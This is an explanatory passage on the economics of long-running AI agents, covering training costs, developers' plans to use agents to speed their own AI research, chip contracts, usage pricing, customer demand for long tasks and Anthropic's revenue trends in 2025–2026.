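The developer may be the best customer for its own long-running agent. It can use an agent that is too expensive to sell, because it pays the cost of serving instead of the list price and keeps whatever the agent discovers. OpenAI already gives its researchers far more inference than most companies allow. The $65 million training bill equals the annual cost of about 210 engineers at $312,000 each. If the new agent made a technical staff of 2,100 people 10% more productive for a year, the gain would cover that bill even if the developer sold no runs.

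Developers' stated plans rely on using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Friar describes a similar cycle at OpenAI, in which agents help researchers improve models and infrastructure, and revenue pays for the next round. Both companies have reason to sound optimistic to investors, but Anthropic made its claim in a securities filing, where misleading statements can lead to lawsuits.

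Fixed contracts for chips can also encourage long runs, because Anthropic saves almost nothing by leaving chips idle when it has to pay for them anyway. Agents that work for days are a good way to use that capacity, and they can run at night, when other customers use less. Anthropic therefore has reason to promote long runs when it has spare chips and to limit them when chips are scarce.

High bills also give developers a reason to make long runs cheaper rather than to stop building agents for them. Microsoft and Anthropic have adopted pricing for some business products that suits long runs because it combines a fee per user with a charge for usage, so a customer who runs agents for days pays for that usage. OpenAI reports that its first inference chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems OpenAI tested, and the company plans to start using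 the chip by the end of 2026. An OpenAI investor told Axios that worries about cost could help the company because its Codex tool gets more out of each token than Claude Code.

Customers are asking for longer work too. By May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, according to OpenAI. That share had grown faster than the shares for shorter tasks, though from a low base. A model estimated the task lengths. One long request is enough for a user to count, so the figure shows interest more than regular use. Many of these users may also have a flat subscription, so they pay nothing extra when they send a long request.

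The case for building longer-running agents looks much stronger than the case for waiting when the work is software that tests can check. Agents already seem cheaper than people for this work, training costs are small compared with developers' revenue, and the same ability helps with the developers' own work. The case for waiting is better for research with expensive experiments and for work that nobody can easily judge, where training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and buyers have good reasons to hesitate. A developer that believes AI can speed up its own research may pay for the training anyway.

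Anthropic's finances show little sign so far that customers' limits have weakened the incentive. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 67 cents in late 2025 to a little over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, while companies such as Uber were introducing their caps. Revenue growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter, as revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on customers' complaints about Anthropic's models and strong competition from OpenAI. The slowdown gives Anthropic more reason to build a better agent if he is right, or a cheaper one if tighter budgets were the cause.
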